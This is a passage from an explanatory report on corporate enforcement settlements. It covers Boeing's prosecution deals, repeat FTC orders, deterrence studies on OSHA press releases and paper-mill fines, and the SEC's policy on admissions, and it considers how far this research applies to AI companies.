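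Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead. The company agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant and didn't have to accept an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he said he had no authority to reject the deal, although he thought it failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

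The families appealed and lost. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal. A lower court had found that the department violated those rights by not consulting the families about the 2021 DPA. The appeals court considered that complaint moot because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from the agreement. In May, the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

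Boeing broke a deferred prosecution agreement and ended up with a non-prosecution agreement and no charge pending in court. It paid more money, and prosecutors can refile the charge if it breaks the new agreement. But they had that power under the old agreement too, and after finding a breach they used it to negotiate another deal. Monaco's 2021 policy had warned that companies in this position might not qualify for a second agreement, and other companies now have reason to doubt such warnings.

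Researchers would also find Boeing's case hard to classify. The 2025 deal settled the charge from 2021, so a study that counts new crimes would not record Boeing as a repeat offender based on these two agreements, though Claypool's list of punished breaches might include the case.

### Google and Twitter

The FTC's repeat cases are closer to the AI settlements because they involve technology companies, consumer protection and the same kind of consent order. In 2011 Google settled allegations that it had used deceptive tactics and broken its privacy promises when it launched Buzz, a social network. The order barred Google from misrepresenting how it protected users' privacy and required independent privacy assessments for 20 years.

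In 2012 the FTC alleged that Google had already broken the order by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would keep Google's advertising cookies from tracking them, and then placing the cookies anyway. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability. That was the largest penalty for breaking an FTC order at the time, but it equaled only about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue. This fits Lund and Sarin's finding on fines and company size.

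Twitter's order also dates from 2011 and followed security lapses that had let hackers take control of accounts. In 2022 the company paid $150 million over allegations that it had broken the order. It had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. The practice lasted from 2013 to 2019 and affected more than 140 million people.

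For most of that time, Twitter would have counted as a success because it was under an order and the FTC had not accused it of anything new. A study that ended in 2018, as Shirley's did, would have recorded seven clean years, although Twitter was offending again in six of them.

Google and Twitter each misled people about their data while under a 2011 FTC order, and Facebook did the same under a 2012 order, paying $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. These cases don't show that such orders generally fail, because the FTC has many companies under order and those that comply get little attention. Without the 2011 orders, the FTC might have collected nothing from Google or Twitter for the later conduct, because it usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

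### How far this applies to AI companies

When Rite Aid settled with the FTC over facial recognition in 2023, the agency also alleged that the company had broken a 2010 order about protecting personal data. But Rite Aid was an old retail chain, so its record is weak evidence of how a start-up that sells chatbots would behave after settling.

The research on criminal settlements covers much larger companies than Workado or Rytr. The companies Shirley studied were publicly traded and had average assets in the tens of billions of dollars, and 36 of the 38 Claypool studied had appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. The results might apply to Google, Meta or Microsoft. Workado and Rytr have far fewer divisions in which an offence could occur, and even a modest fine is a burden for them, so by Lund and Sarin's reasoning they should be easier to deter than a bank.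 But a start-up may have less to lose, because a company about to run out of money won't worry much about a penalty five years away.

The settlements also differ in type. Apart from Cruise, the AI companies discussed so far signed civil deals, with no criminal charge that prosecutors could revive. Evidence comparing DPAs with guilty pleas therefore has little bearing on whether an assurance in Texas works better than a trial.

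Kluin and colleagues suggest studying offences against the stages of a company's life, since each stage brings its own risks. A young AI company may break rules because it has no compliance staff, and stop once it hires some. In a before-and-after study, this effect of growth would look like an effect of the settlement. Growth could also make a settlement look ineffective, if the company's user base grows a hundredfold afterwards and the number of complaints grows with it.

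AI companies also change too fast for research on repeat offenses. Twitter's penalty came nine years after the violation began, but Cruise closed within months of settling, Character.AI went into bankruptcy the same year it agreed to settle with the families, and the FTC withdrew Rytr's order after a year. Researchers would have to drop all three or count them as not having reoffended, which isn't evidence of reform when a company no longer has a product or an order to violate.

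Even if all the companies survived, there would be too few of them to estimate the repeat rate reliably. Suppose seven AI companies settle and none reoffends over the next five years. A true repeat rate of 35% would produce that result about one time in 20, so the result could not rule out a rate far above the 7.7% from Claypool's count. With 100 companies and no repeats, the same calculation would rule out rates above about 3%.

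Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a repeat. Workado's order covers claims about how well its detectors work, so advertising another untested accuracy figure would break the order and appear in the data. The data would not show a repeat if the company released another detector that missed half of all AI-written text but made no claim about its accuracy, even though customers would have the same faulty product as before.

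## Whether other companies learn from a published penalty

A settlement that fails to reform the company that signs it may still change how other companies behave. This effect, called general deterrence, is in some ways easier to study than reoffending, because one published penalty can reach hundreds of companies outside the case. The best evidence comes from workplace safety and water pollution, where regulators keep records on both penalised and unpenalised companies.

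### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, fines employers when its inspectors find violations. In 2009 OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020) used this rule in *Regulation by Shaming* to measure how publicity about one workplace affects other workplaces.

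Johnson compared what inspectors later found at the neighbours of factories with penalties just above and just below the cutoff for publicity. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, and employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below the cutoff because OSHA did not disclose it. Publicity was therefore close to random near the cutoff. Comparing the neighbours of all publicised and unpublicised violators would have been misleading, because the publicised ones had committed worse violations and might be in more dangerous areas.

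The regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly. According to Johnson's online appendix, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Workplaces in the same sector and within 5 km of a facility just above the cutoff went on to have 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than those near a facility just below it. Johnson divides 0.40 by 0.24 to estimate the effect of each press release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73% from an average of 2.3.

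The table gives the effect over wider areas. The ranges in the last column follow from the standard errors.

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Fall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.7 | 73% | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| Up to 10 km | 0.8 | 37% | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| Up to 25 km | 0.8 | 37% | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| Up to 50 km | 0.7 | 30% | 0.2 to 1.2 |

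People usually quote the 73% figure, but it is the least certain. Its range runs from a fall in violations of about a fifth to one of more than 100%, which is impossible. A reduction of around a third over a wider area is a safer summary, and it is still large given how little a press release costs. The improvement showed no clear sign of fading over three years. In Johnson's 2017 draft, workplaces in other sectors did not improve at any distance.

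Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The draft put the number at 40 or more, counting only the 20 or so inspected workplaces within 5 km. The figure depends heavily on how many workplaces count as neighbours. Johnson's 2022 slides include a comparison that depends less on this count, in which workplaces within 50 km improved about 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one.

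The press releases also seem to have prevented injuries. In the draft, groups of workplaces near a facility just above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or other very serious accident over the next three years. Such accidents are rare, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Did the neighbours learn what to fix?

OSHA's press releases were specific. One from 2009, about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, listed missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. The manager of another poultry plant could read that in the local paper and check for the same hazards.

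Johnson's data can be used to check whether managers did this. If they learned about particular hazards, violations of the safety standards that the publicised workplace had broken should have fallen more than other violations. Both kinds fell by 0.22 per inspection. Because the first kind was less common to begin with, it fell by 25% and the other by 15%, but the margins of error are too wide to show a real difference. Johnson ran this test to find out whether employers were learning OSHA's enforcement priorities, and concluded that they weren't. The result is equally poor evidence that they were learning about particular hazards, and they appear instead to have improved their compliance in general.

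The results on trade unions support the same conclusion. After a press release, neighbours within 10 km improved substantially where unions were strong but not at all where they were weak, although managers in both kinds of area could read the same technical details. Johnson's explanation is that employers fear workers will use bad publicity to demand, for example, safer conditions or higher pay, and that workers with little bargaining power can't use it effectively.

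General caution was enough to prevent violations because employers already knew how to put up a guardrail and needed only a reason to do it. An AI developer may have plenty of reason to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice but not know how to.

OSHA's announcements also differ from most settlements because the agency was describing, in its own words, penalties it had just imposed. An agency that settles can still publish its own account, but the company may dispute it, as Pieces did in Texas.

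### Fines compared with consent orders

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills that had to report their water pollution every month. In the year after a state fined one mill, the violation rate among all mills in that state fell by about two-thirds. A little over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so among 100 mills, violations would fall from about 24 a year to eight. The effect was less than half as strong in the second year.

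The fined mill improved only slightly more than the other mills. Shimshack and Ward conclude that a fine works mainly by convincing every mill that the regulator is willing to impose one. The size of the fine mattered much less. A fine 10% larger reduced the chance of a violation by only about 1%.

Mills could have responded to a fine by under-reporting their pollution instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward compared months when an inspector was present with months when none was, and found no sign of under-reporting. A harder problem is that a state may fine a mill because new officials have decided to enforce the rules more strictly, and mills may be responding to the new officials as well as the fine. The study accounts for inspections and formal orders, but the officials may also have made unrecorded threats.

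Shimshack and Ward found that enforcement without fines had no detectable effect on compliance, either at the paper mill concerned or at any other. They grouped formal orders, notices of noncompliance and consent orders together in this category. Pieces, Evolv and Workado all settled without paying a fine. If AI companies respond as paper mills did, those settlements deterred few other companies.

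The comparison with paper mills is imperfect. A consent order with a paper mill might get no attention outside the industry, whereas news outlets covered the Evolv case and schools could cancel their contracts. The study also can't separate consent orders from weaker measures such as notices, so it could have missed an effect of consent orders alone.

In a review of this kind of research, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed substantial general deterrence among the findings with strong support. It listed the role of the regulator's reputation among findings that the literature suggests but hasn't conclusively shown.

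### Hearing about a penalty may not be enough

In both studies, the companies that responded to a penalty may have been the ones that heard about it. *Punish One, Teach A Hundred* (D'Acunto, Weber and Xie, 2022) examines punishments that Chinese regulators announced publicly, so everyone had the same information. The regulators punished state-owned companies listed on the stock market for fraudulent loan guarantees, in which a company promises to repay the debts of a business connected to its controlling shareholder. If that business defaults, the company's other shareholders bear the loss.

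After the first such punishment in an area, other state-owned companies there cut their loan guarantees by 2.4 percentage points of total assets. Private companies in the same area and state-owned companies elsewhere barely reacted. D'Acunto and colleagues argue that a punishment has a stronger effect on companies that are similar and close to the punished one, even if other companies know just as much about it.

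Chief executives' incentives also affected how companies reacted. State-owned companies reacted less if their chief executive was within two years of compulsory retirement, and more if the chief executive was new and could blame a predecessor for the existing guarantees. An AI company's founder who has spent years promoting a product may find it similarly awkward to withdraw it after a competitor's penalty.

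The companies cut loan guarantees in general, including legal ones, and the businesses that had relied on them borrowed less. This caution reduces fraud, but it doesn't require anyone to work out which guarantees were dangerous. A developer that blocks every medical question after a competitor's penalty would be doing much the same thing.

A published penalty can also completely fail to deter other companies. Chu and Fang (2020), in *Punish one, teach a hundred*, studied Chinese companies that shared an executive with a punished company, where that executive was also punished. Financial misstatements fell at the punished companies but rose at the connected ones. Perhaps the connected companies saw from the inside that the punishment was bearable, though that is only a guess.

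### What managers remember

Statistical studies of companies' behavior don't show what their managers knew. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) asked managers directly. They chose eight serious pollution cases that the EPA had announced in 2000, then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states.

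Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, though 89% could recall at least one fine against a company somewhere. They often remembered few details. One said of an offender, "I think he screwed up and then tried to cover it up." Another remembered only that somebody had dumped something in a creek and killed a lot of fish. Respondents who guessed the fine in their industry's case usually guessed about a tenth of the real figure or less.

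Even so, 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. The most common action, at 57%, was to review existing programmes, and about a third had installed new equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20% had acted because of the particular case in their industry.

These are managers' own accounts of their diligence, so they may overstate it. Managers who could describe more cases were more likely to have acted, but that might be because conscientious managers both follow the news and maintain their equipment.

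According to standard deterrence theory, a penalty changes other companies' behaviour by making them think punishment is more likely. The survey offers little support for this. Managers who knew of more penalties mostly didn't think detection or punishment was more likely, and those who thought it more likely weren't more inclined to act. Thornton and colleagues suggest that most companies already intend to comply, and that a penalty elsewhere reminds them to check that their procedures are working and reassures them that competitors who cut corners get caught.

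A reminder is useful only to a company that has procedures to check. One of the eight cases shows how much a good description can add. A chemical plant in Kentucky stored fuming sulphuric acid in a tank with cast-iron pipes instead of steel ones. The iron corroded, nobody inspected it, and about 24,000 gallons of acid solution escaped, forcing 1,000 people to leave their homes. That account answers the first two questions of the test for usable safety knowledge, and it points to a repair, so anyone who stores the same acid can check their own pipes.

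Kentucky's chemical companies also reported more action than any other group in the survey, with 93% responding to a penalty in some way and 75% changing their monitoring. The clear technical lesson may not explain this, because the question covered any penalty they had ever heard of, the group was small, and chemical companies were more likely to be large, which itself made action more likely. The survey would have settled the matter if it had asked managers whether they had checked their pipes.

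### FTC settlements as a kind of precedent

Lawyers and compliance officers follow other companies' cases much more closely than the managers in that survey did. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers identified as leaders by their peers. They found that the FTC's emergence as a privacy regulator, along with advocates, the media, market pressure and the growth of the privacy profession, had helped move companies beyond paperwork such as consent forms and toward paying more attention to whether a practice would violate customers' expectations.

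These interviewees were leaders, so they were probably better informed than the average privacy officer. It is also hard to say how much of the change came from the FTC, because many other pressures were pushing the same way. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that for later research they also interviewed engineers at the companies, who would be better able to say whether a legal case had changed a product.

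In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that FTC privacy settlements work like common law, which judges build up case by case as each decision guides the next. The FTC had been bringing privacy cases since the late 1990s, but nearly all had ended in settlements, so companies had hardly any court decisions to consult and used the settlements instead. Solove and Hartzog write that privacy lawyers and officers study them "as if they were pronouncements by the Chairman of the Federal Reserve".

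Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's settlements, read together, work like a body of common law. They were responding to critics who said that the agency acted arbitrarily and gave companies little guidance. The early cases mostly held companies to promises in their own privacy policies. Over time the FTC's standards became more specific, until some resembled rules. The agency also began to expect every company to follow accepted good practice, set minimum protections that applied whatever a company had promised, and held some companies responsible for harm they had caused only indirectly.

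A settlement binds only the company that signs it. Since no judge has ruled on the FTC's allegations, another company accused of the same practice can make the agency prove its case from the beginning. New commissioners can also reverse the agency's position, as they did on Rytr. The FTC's current leadership also seems less keen on general rules. Its head of consumer protection, Mufarrige, told a conference that it is hard to derive abstract privacy rules that suit all circumstances, according to AdExchanger's *FTC consumer protection chief no easy answers on privacy only trade offs*.

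This reply is correct about legal force, but Solove and Hartzog's claim is mainly about influence. A company that wants to avoid a similar case has good reason to follow a settlement that doesn't bind it. But that influence depends on companies expecting the FTC to keep bringing similar cases, and a reversal like the one in Rytr's case weakens that expectation.

The more serious limit for AI is that the FTC can use a settlement of this kind to turn good practice into a general expectation only if somebody has already worked out what good practice is. The Workado order is a promising example. Its list of required test records describes how a competent engineer would evaluate a detector, so a competitor could use it as a checklist. But engineers had worked out those methods long before the case. Developers don't yet agree on how to prevent some other failures, such as a chatbot gradually drawing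 a vulnerable teenager into talk of suicide. In those cases, the FTC can require a result but can't tell companies how to achieve it.

A body of precedent also needs many similar cases. The FTC's privacy settlements had been accumulating for over 15 years when Solove and Hartzog wrote about them. The published AI settlements concern very different products, so the lessons of one rarely apply to another.

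### Forced and voluntary recalls

Companies might learn more from a failure when they choose to investigate it than when a regulator forces them to. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, tested this with data on all recalls by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Some theories predict that outside pressure prompts a company to investigate thoroughly. Others predict that it makes the company defensive, so it does what the regulator asks and changes little else.

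The second prediction had more support. After voluntary recalls, carmakers had fewer forced recalls in later years than they did after forced ones. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to shallower learning when a regulator orders the recall. The effect differed between specialist carmakers and those with a broad range of models.

Haunschild and Rhee measured learning by the number of later forced recalls, so their result has another possible explanation. A carmaker that gets into the habit of recalling cars voluntarily will leave the regulator fewer recalls to force, and would appear to have learned even if its cars were no safer. Later studies haven't settled whether experience reduces future recalls. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, which looks at food, describes earlier findings on this as mixed.

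The food study also distinguishes recalls caused by a departure from the design, such as a contaminated batch, from recalls caused by a dangerous design. A competitor can respond to the first kind by checking its own production line, but to learn from the second it has to understand the design. The Cruise crash was closer to the second kind, since Exponent found no broken part or coding error. Most of what developers need to learn from each other about AI models probably also concerns design problems.

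The carmakers Haunschild and Rhee studied were learning from their own recalls, with full access to their engineers and records. If they learned little from a recall that a regulator forced on them, a competitor that reads only the public notice is unlikely to learn more. So an order that merely forces a company to act may leave everyone else with a poor explanation.

### Why AI companies may learn less

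Nobody seems to have run a study like Johnson's on AI companies, so we can only infer how they respond to each other's penalties. Most of the conditions that made publicity effective elsewhere are weak or missing in the AI industry.

The strongest responses to a penalty came from neighbours in the same sector, whereas AI companies sell to customers all over the world. That difference may matter less than the other problems, because the largest developers are few, compete directly and follow each other's news. They may be closer peers than two factories 5 km apart. But a small clinic or shop, like thousands of other businesses that buy AI tools, may never hear about a settlement with another company's supplier.

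Unfamiliar hazards are a bigger obstacle. OSHA enforces hundreds of written safety standards, and a paper mill's permit sets a numerical limit on its pollution, but Pieces could say that its industry had no common way to classify errors in AI summaries. Without an agreed limit, a competitor that hears about a penalty can't easily tell whether its own product is acceptable. Its simplest response is to soften its advertising or withdraw a feature.

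AI companies also don't face routine checks like those in these studies. OSHA inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, but it could inspect any of them. Inspectors visited the average paper mill about once a year, and mills also filed monthly reports. State attorneys general and the FTC mostly open AI cases after a complaint or a press report, so a developer whose failures are hard for users to notice could reasonably expect to escape attention.

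The last condition is that bad publicity reaches people who can punish the company. In Johnson's study these were the company's workers, and only where unions were strong. An individual who uses a free chatbot has little leverage, but a hospital group or a school district has more because it signs large contracts and can demand test results before renewing them. Publicity about AI failures may therefore work better for products sold to institutions than for those sold to the public.

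The same lack of routine checks makes it hard for researchers to measure any effect, but outsiders can often test AI products without permission, unlike factories. Researchers could run competitors' detectors on the same set of non-academic texts before and after a settlement like Workado's. If the detectors caught more AI-written text afterwards, and detectors for other kinds of content didn't improve in the same period, that would suggest a technical lesson had spread. If the companies changed only the accuracy claims on their websites, they would have learned a legal lesson but probably not a technical one.

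## What admissions and agreed facts add

A competitor that wants to learn from a settlement needs to know what happened and whether it can trust the account. Critics of no-admit settlements often instead want the company to acknowledge publicly that it broke the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has faced this criticism for years, and its cases provide most of the evidence on what admissions add.

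### Why companies resist admissions

Companies' main fear about admitting fault is that other claimants will use the admission in court. Suppose a chatbot developer faces 200 more claims of $1 million each, and admitting a fault would raise each claimant's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. The admission would add $60 million to what the developer expects to pay, so it would rather pay an extra $50 million in fines than admit the fault.

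Mondaq's *Admissions of wrongdoing are the final frontier in civil fraud* reports that private plaintiffs had rarely used admissions from government settlements. But an admission can also hurt people other than the one who makes it. Winship and Robbennolt, in *An Empirical Study of Admissions in SEC Settlements*, describe the case of Michael French, a lawyer for the wealthy Wyly brothers. French admitted to the SEC that he had helped hide trades offshore, and his admissions reportedly came up repeatedly at the brothers' trial.

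Companies also worry about their licences. A convicted company can lose its right to manufacture drugs or drill for oil, according to Buell's *Liability and Admissions of Wrongdoing in Public Enforcement of Law*, and a civil admission can do similar damage on a smaller scale. In one case mentioned by Mondaq, a regulator relied on a person's admissions to the SEC to exclude them from some kinds of insurance work. Admissions can also affect a company's insurance, because policies for directors and officers commonly exclude deliberate fraud, and under some of them an admission is enough to prove it.

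The accounting firm Arthur Andersen could have avoided its trial by admitting what it had done. Buell, who took part in the negotiations as a government lawyer, reports that the firm turned down an NPA before its indictment and a DPA after it, and that its main stated reason both times was having to admit the facts.

### Allegations, findings, agreed facts and admissions

A settlement can contain any combination of four kinds of statement about what a company did.

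| Statement | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | The agency's claim about what happened | The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid |
| Agency finding | A statement in the agency's own order that something happened, which no trial has tested if the case settled | The SEC's order against Knight Capital |
| Agreed statement of facts | An account that the company accepts as true | The sequence of the crash in NHTSA's consent order with Cruise |
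| Admission of liability | The company's acceptance that it broke the law, sometimes including what it knew or intended | Cruise's admission that it filed a false report |

The order against Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows how much an agency can publish without an admission. On 1 August 2012 a software failure at Knight produced millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes, which cost the company more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure through these steps:

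1. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It contained an old feature, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter told Power Peg to stop once it had filled the customer's order.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
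4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
5. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when to stop.

The faulty server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally didn't read messages of that type, and nobody acted on these.

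This account is enough to answer the first three questions of the test for usable safety knowledge. Any company that updates software on many servers can check whether all of them run the same version and whether old code could start running again. According to the SEC, Knight paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, but it neither admitted nor denied the findings. Other firms also heard about the failures through their lawyers. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* listed several for clients and linked them to a rule the SEC had proposed for critical trading systems.

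The order is probably so detailed because the rule Knight broke requires brokers to have adequate controls over their market access. The SEC therefore had to explain which controls were missing.

John Masiz's settlement is the reverse of Knight's. In 2017 he agreed to pay $120,000 and admitted that his conduct had violated two provisions of securities law, but he admitted no facts, so a reader can't learn from the admission how he broke them. In two other settlements that Winship and Robbennolt found, the companies and individuals admitted only that a hearing officer had "determined" that they had violated the law.

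When a company agrees to a detailed account, it gives readers a reason to believe it. This matters more when outsiders can't check the facts themselves. An admission from Workado would have added little, since outsiders can repeat the tests. Nobody outside Knight could inspect the eighth server, so readers had to trust the SEC's investigation. An agreed statement of facts would have given them more confidence in it.

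### The SEC's policy and the Citigroup case

In 1972 the SEC adopted Rule 202.5(e), under which it would not settle a case with a sanction if the defendant publicly denied the allegations. The SEC wanted to avoid giving the impression that it punished people for things that had not happened. Defendants did not have to admit the allegations but had to promise not to deny them, an arrangement that became known as the "no admit, no deny" policy.

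The best-known challenge to the SEC's policy of settling without requiring admissions came from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. In November 2011 he refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the SEC and Citigroup over the bank's sale of mortgage-related investments, and set the case for trial. He called the policy "hallowed by history, but not by reason". He wrote that without any admission, he had no assurance that the order he was asked to sign had a basis in fact. Fiss had made much the same objection to settlements in 1984.

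An appeals court overturned Rakoff's decision on 4 June 2014. It held that a judge may not make the SEC prove its allegations before approving a settlement, explaining that "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism" (JD Supra, *Judge Rakoff Reversed by Second Circuit*). The judge should instead ask whether the settlement is fair and reasonable and whether it would harm the public interest (Burr & Forman, *Second Circuit Reverses SDNY In SEC-Citigroup Settlement Case*). Rakoff then approved the settlement, writing that the ruling had left him with "nothing but sour grapes" (Edwards, 2016, *Of Truth, Pragmatism, and Sour Grapes*).

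After this ruling, judges in that court's territory can't refuse a settlement simply because nobody has proved the facts, even if they want to know what went wrong. If there is to be an admission, the agency has to ask for it.

The SEC had started to seek admissions while the appeal was pending. In 2012 it stopped using the "neither admit nor deny" wording for defendants who had already been convicted or had admitted the same conduct in a criminal case. In 2013 its new chair, Mary Jo White, announced that it would seek admissions where there was a special need for public accountability. Her examples included cases in which many investors had been harmed and cases in which making the facts clear would send the market an important message. That September, JPMorgan Chase admitted facts and a violation of securities law over the "London Whale" trades, which had lost about $6 billion.

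### What the 2013 policy changed

Winship and Robbennolt, law professors at the University of Illinois, searched for every settlement the SEC announced in fiscal years 2010 to 2017 that included an admission. They found 96, with 12 in the first four years and 84 in the last four. But those 84 were equal to only 2.6% of the enforcement actions the SEC filed in the same four years.

Some critics complained that the SEC was picking on small offenders. The evidence is mixed. The total payment was under $1 million in 44 of the 96 settlements, but seven of the ten largest SEC penalties against public companies between 2010 and 2016 came with some kind of admission.

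Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that most of the companies had admitted only broad facts, not violations of specific laws. Winship and Robbennolt counted facts in 95 of the 96 settlements, a violation of the law in 62, and something about the defendant's state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness, in 50. Warren's objection makes sense if the purpose is to hold companies accountable. For a competitor trying to avoid the same failure, the facts are the useful part, provided they are specific. Some settlements had long factual annexes, while others briefly summarised a guilty plea.

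Four of the settlements concerned faulty software or human error. Financial companies had sent the SEC incomplete or inaccurate trading data, partly because of coding mistakes. One of them, Citigroup, settled a case in 2016 about 15 years of incomplete data. A software developer might learn more from a documented coding error than from an admission of insider trading, although critics dismissed cases about bad paperwork as too minor for this policy.

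Admissions also don't always end the argument over what an organization did. When the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey settled for $400,000 in 2017, the SEC announced that the Port Authority had admitted wrongdoing. The Port Authority replied that it had admitted only negligent conduct.

### The end of the no-deny rule

On 18 May 2026 the SEC rescinded Rule 202.5(e), effective 21 May. Companies can still settle without admitting anything, but they may now also deny the allegations in public. The SEC can still negotiate for an admission, and it may still restrict denials when a defendant has been convicted of the same conduct or has pleaded guilty to it. It promised not to enforce the no-deny clauses in old settlements.

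The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) gives several reasons for dropping the rule. If a defendant broke the promise not to publicly deny the allegations, the agency could only ask to reopen the case, and it knew of no time in more than 50 years when it had done so. Social media had made it harder to tell a public denial from a private one. Most other federal agencies seemed to manage without such a rule. Dropping it would also allow the SEC to settle with defendants who refused to make the promise.

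The SEC acknowledged that the rule could make it appear to be shielding itself from criticism. Opponents had long called the rule a gag. In a 2011 opinion, a court complained that the SEC neither proved its claims nor obtained admissions, and instead resorted to "gagging" defendants' right to deny the claims. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, presented the rescission as a matter of free speech, in a statement quoted in Reed Smith's *SEC Ends Decades-Old Gag Rule*. The SEC rescinded the rule for policy reasons and did not concede that it was unconstitutional. Two appeals courts had upheld it.

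Supporters of the old rule argued that without it, a company could settle and then tell the public that the case had no basis, after the SEC had given up its chance to prove it at trial. Some lawyers also predicted that without the rule the SEC would demand tougher terms or write harsher orders, making settlements harder to reach. Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* points out that this may not happen if the SEC thinks companies' promises not to deny the allegations were worth little. The US commodities regulator has repealed a similar policy, according to the Federal Register's *Rescission of Policy Relating to the Acceptance of Settlements* (2026).

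For other companies, the effect of the change depends on what the denials contain. A blanket denial, like the one from Pieces, makes the agency's account less credible without offering an alternative. A specific denial could be useful. If Knight had been free to say the SEC misdescribed the fault, and had explained how, engineers could have compared the two accounts. The old rule discouraged companies from correcting even mistakes in a complaint. But a company worried about private lawsuits will probably prefer the blanket denial, because a technical explanation would give claimants more material for their cases.

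### Statements of facts in the United Kingdom

In the UK, a judge must approve a DPA, and the prosecutor normally publishes a statement of facts with it. The judge therefore has the kind of account that Rakoff lacked.

Standard Bank signed the first UK DPA in November 2015, in a bribery case involving its sister company in Tanzania. Winship and Robbennolt quote a passage from the statement of facts about a 1% fee promised to a firm called EGMA. According to the statement, the sister company's chief executive and another person intended the fee to induce government representatives to favour the two banks' bid for a financing deal.

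That passage identifies who was to receive the money, how the fee was calculated, what it was for and what the people involved intended. A compliance officer at another bank could search for other government deals in which an outside firm receives a percentage for no obvious reason. Standard Bank also settled with the SEC and made the same admissions it had made in the UK, so both authorities used one statement of facts.

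The UK system has limits as a model for AI. Prosecutors can offer DPAs only for certain economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, so a developer that was merely careless about safety would not qualify. The prosecutor and the company also negotiate the statement, so Fiss's doubts about findings written by the parties still apply. A judge can reject an implausible account but may not know that the company left out an awkward test result. And the statement has to explain the offence, which in a software fraud could mean explaining the lie but not the fault it concealed, as happened with Cruise.

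### Would demanding admissions reduce the number of settlements?

Even a small fall in the settlement rate could sharply reduce the number of cases an agency can handle. Suppose a trial takes as much staff time as ten settlements, and an agency can handle 100 cases a year when 95 of them settle. If demanding admissions lowered the settlement rate to 85%, the same staff could handle only about 62 cases.

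There is little evidence on whether the rate would fall that much. Some defendants do refuse, as Arthur Andersen did. According to White, the City of Miami went to trial against the SEC in 2016 primarily because it would not make admissions. But the 2013 policy did not visibly slow the SEC, which filed 676 enforcement actions in the 2013 financial year and 868 in 2016. This is a weak test because so few settlements included an admission, and a strict policy might have had a very different effect.

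Winship and Robbennolt also point out that their data cover only the final agreements. The SEC may have asked for admissions in many more cases and dropped the demand in return for something else, such as a larger payment. If so, the policy also influenced settlements that contain no admission.

Criminal prosecutions show that most cases can settle even when admissions are standard. Federal prosecutors strongly discourage pleas in which the defendant doesn't admit the facts, yet about 97% of federal criminal cases between 2005 and 2011 ended in guilty pleas. But prosecutors can threaten a conviction and offer a lighter penalty, while the FTC often has much less to bargain with. A company like Evolv, which paid no fine, might have chosen a trial over an admission that schools and shareholders could use against it.

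Buell concludes that agencies should sometimes settle without admissions to save money, but should not always do so. If a company knows the agency will never ask for an admission, the agency can't use one in bargaining. Winship similarly told the University of Illinois that enforcement could hardly be efficient if agencies required an admission of wrongdoing in every settlement.

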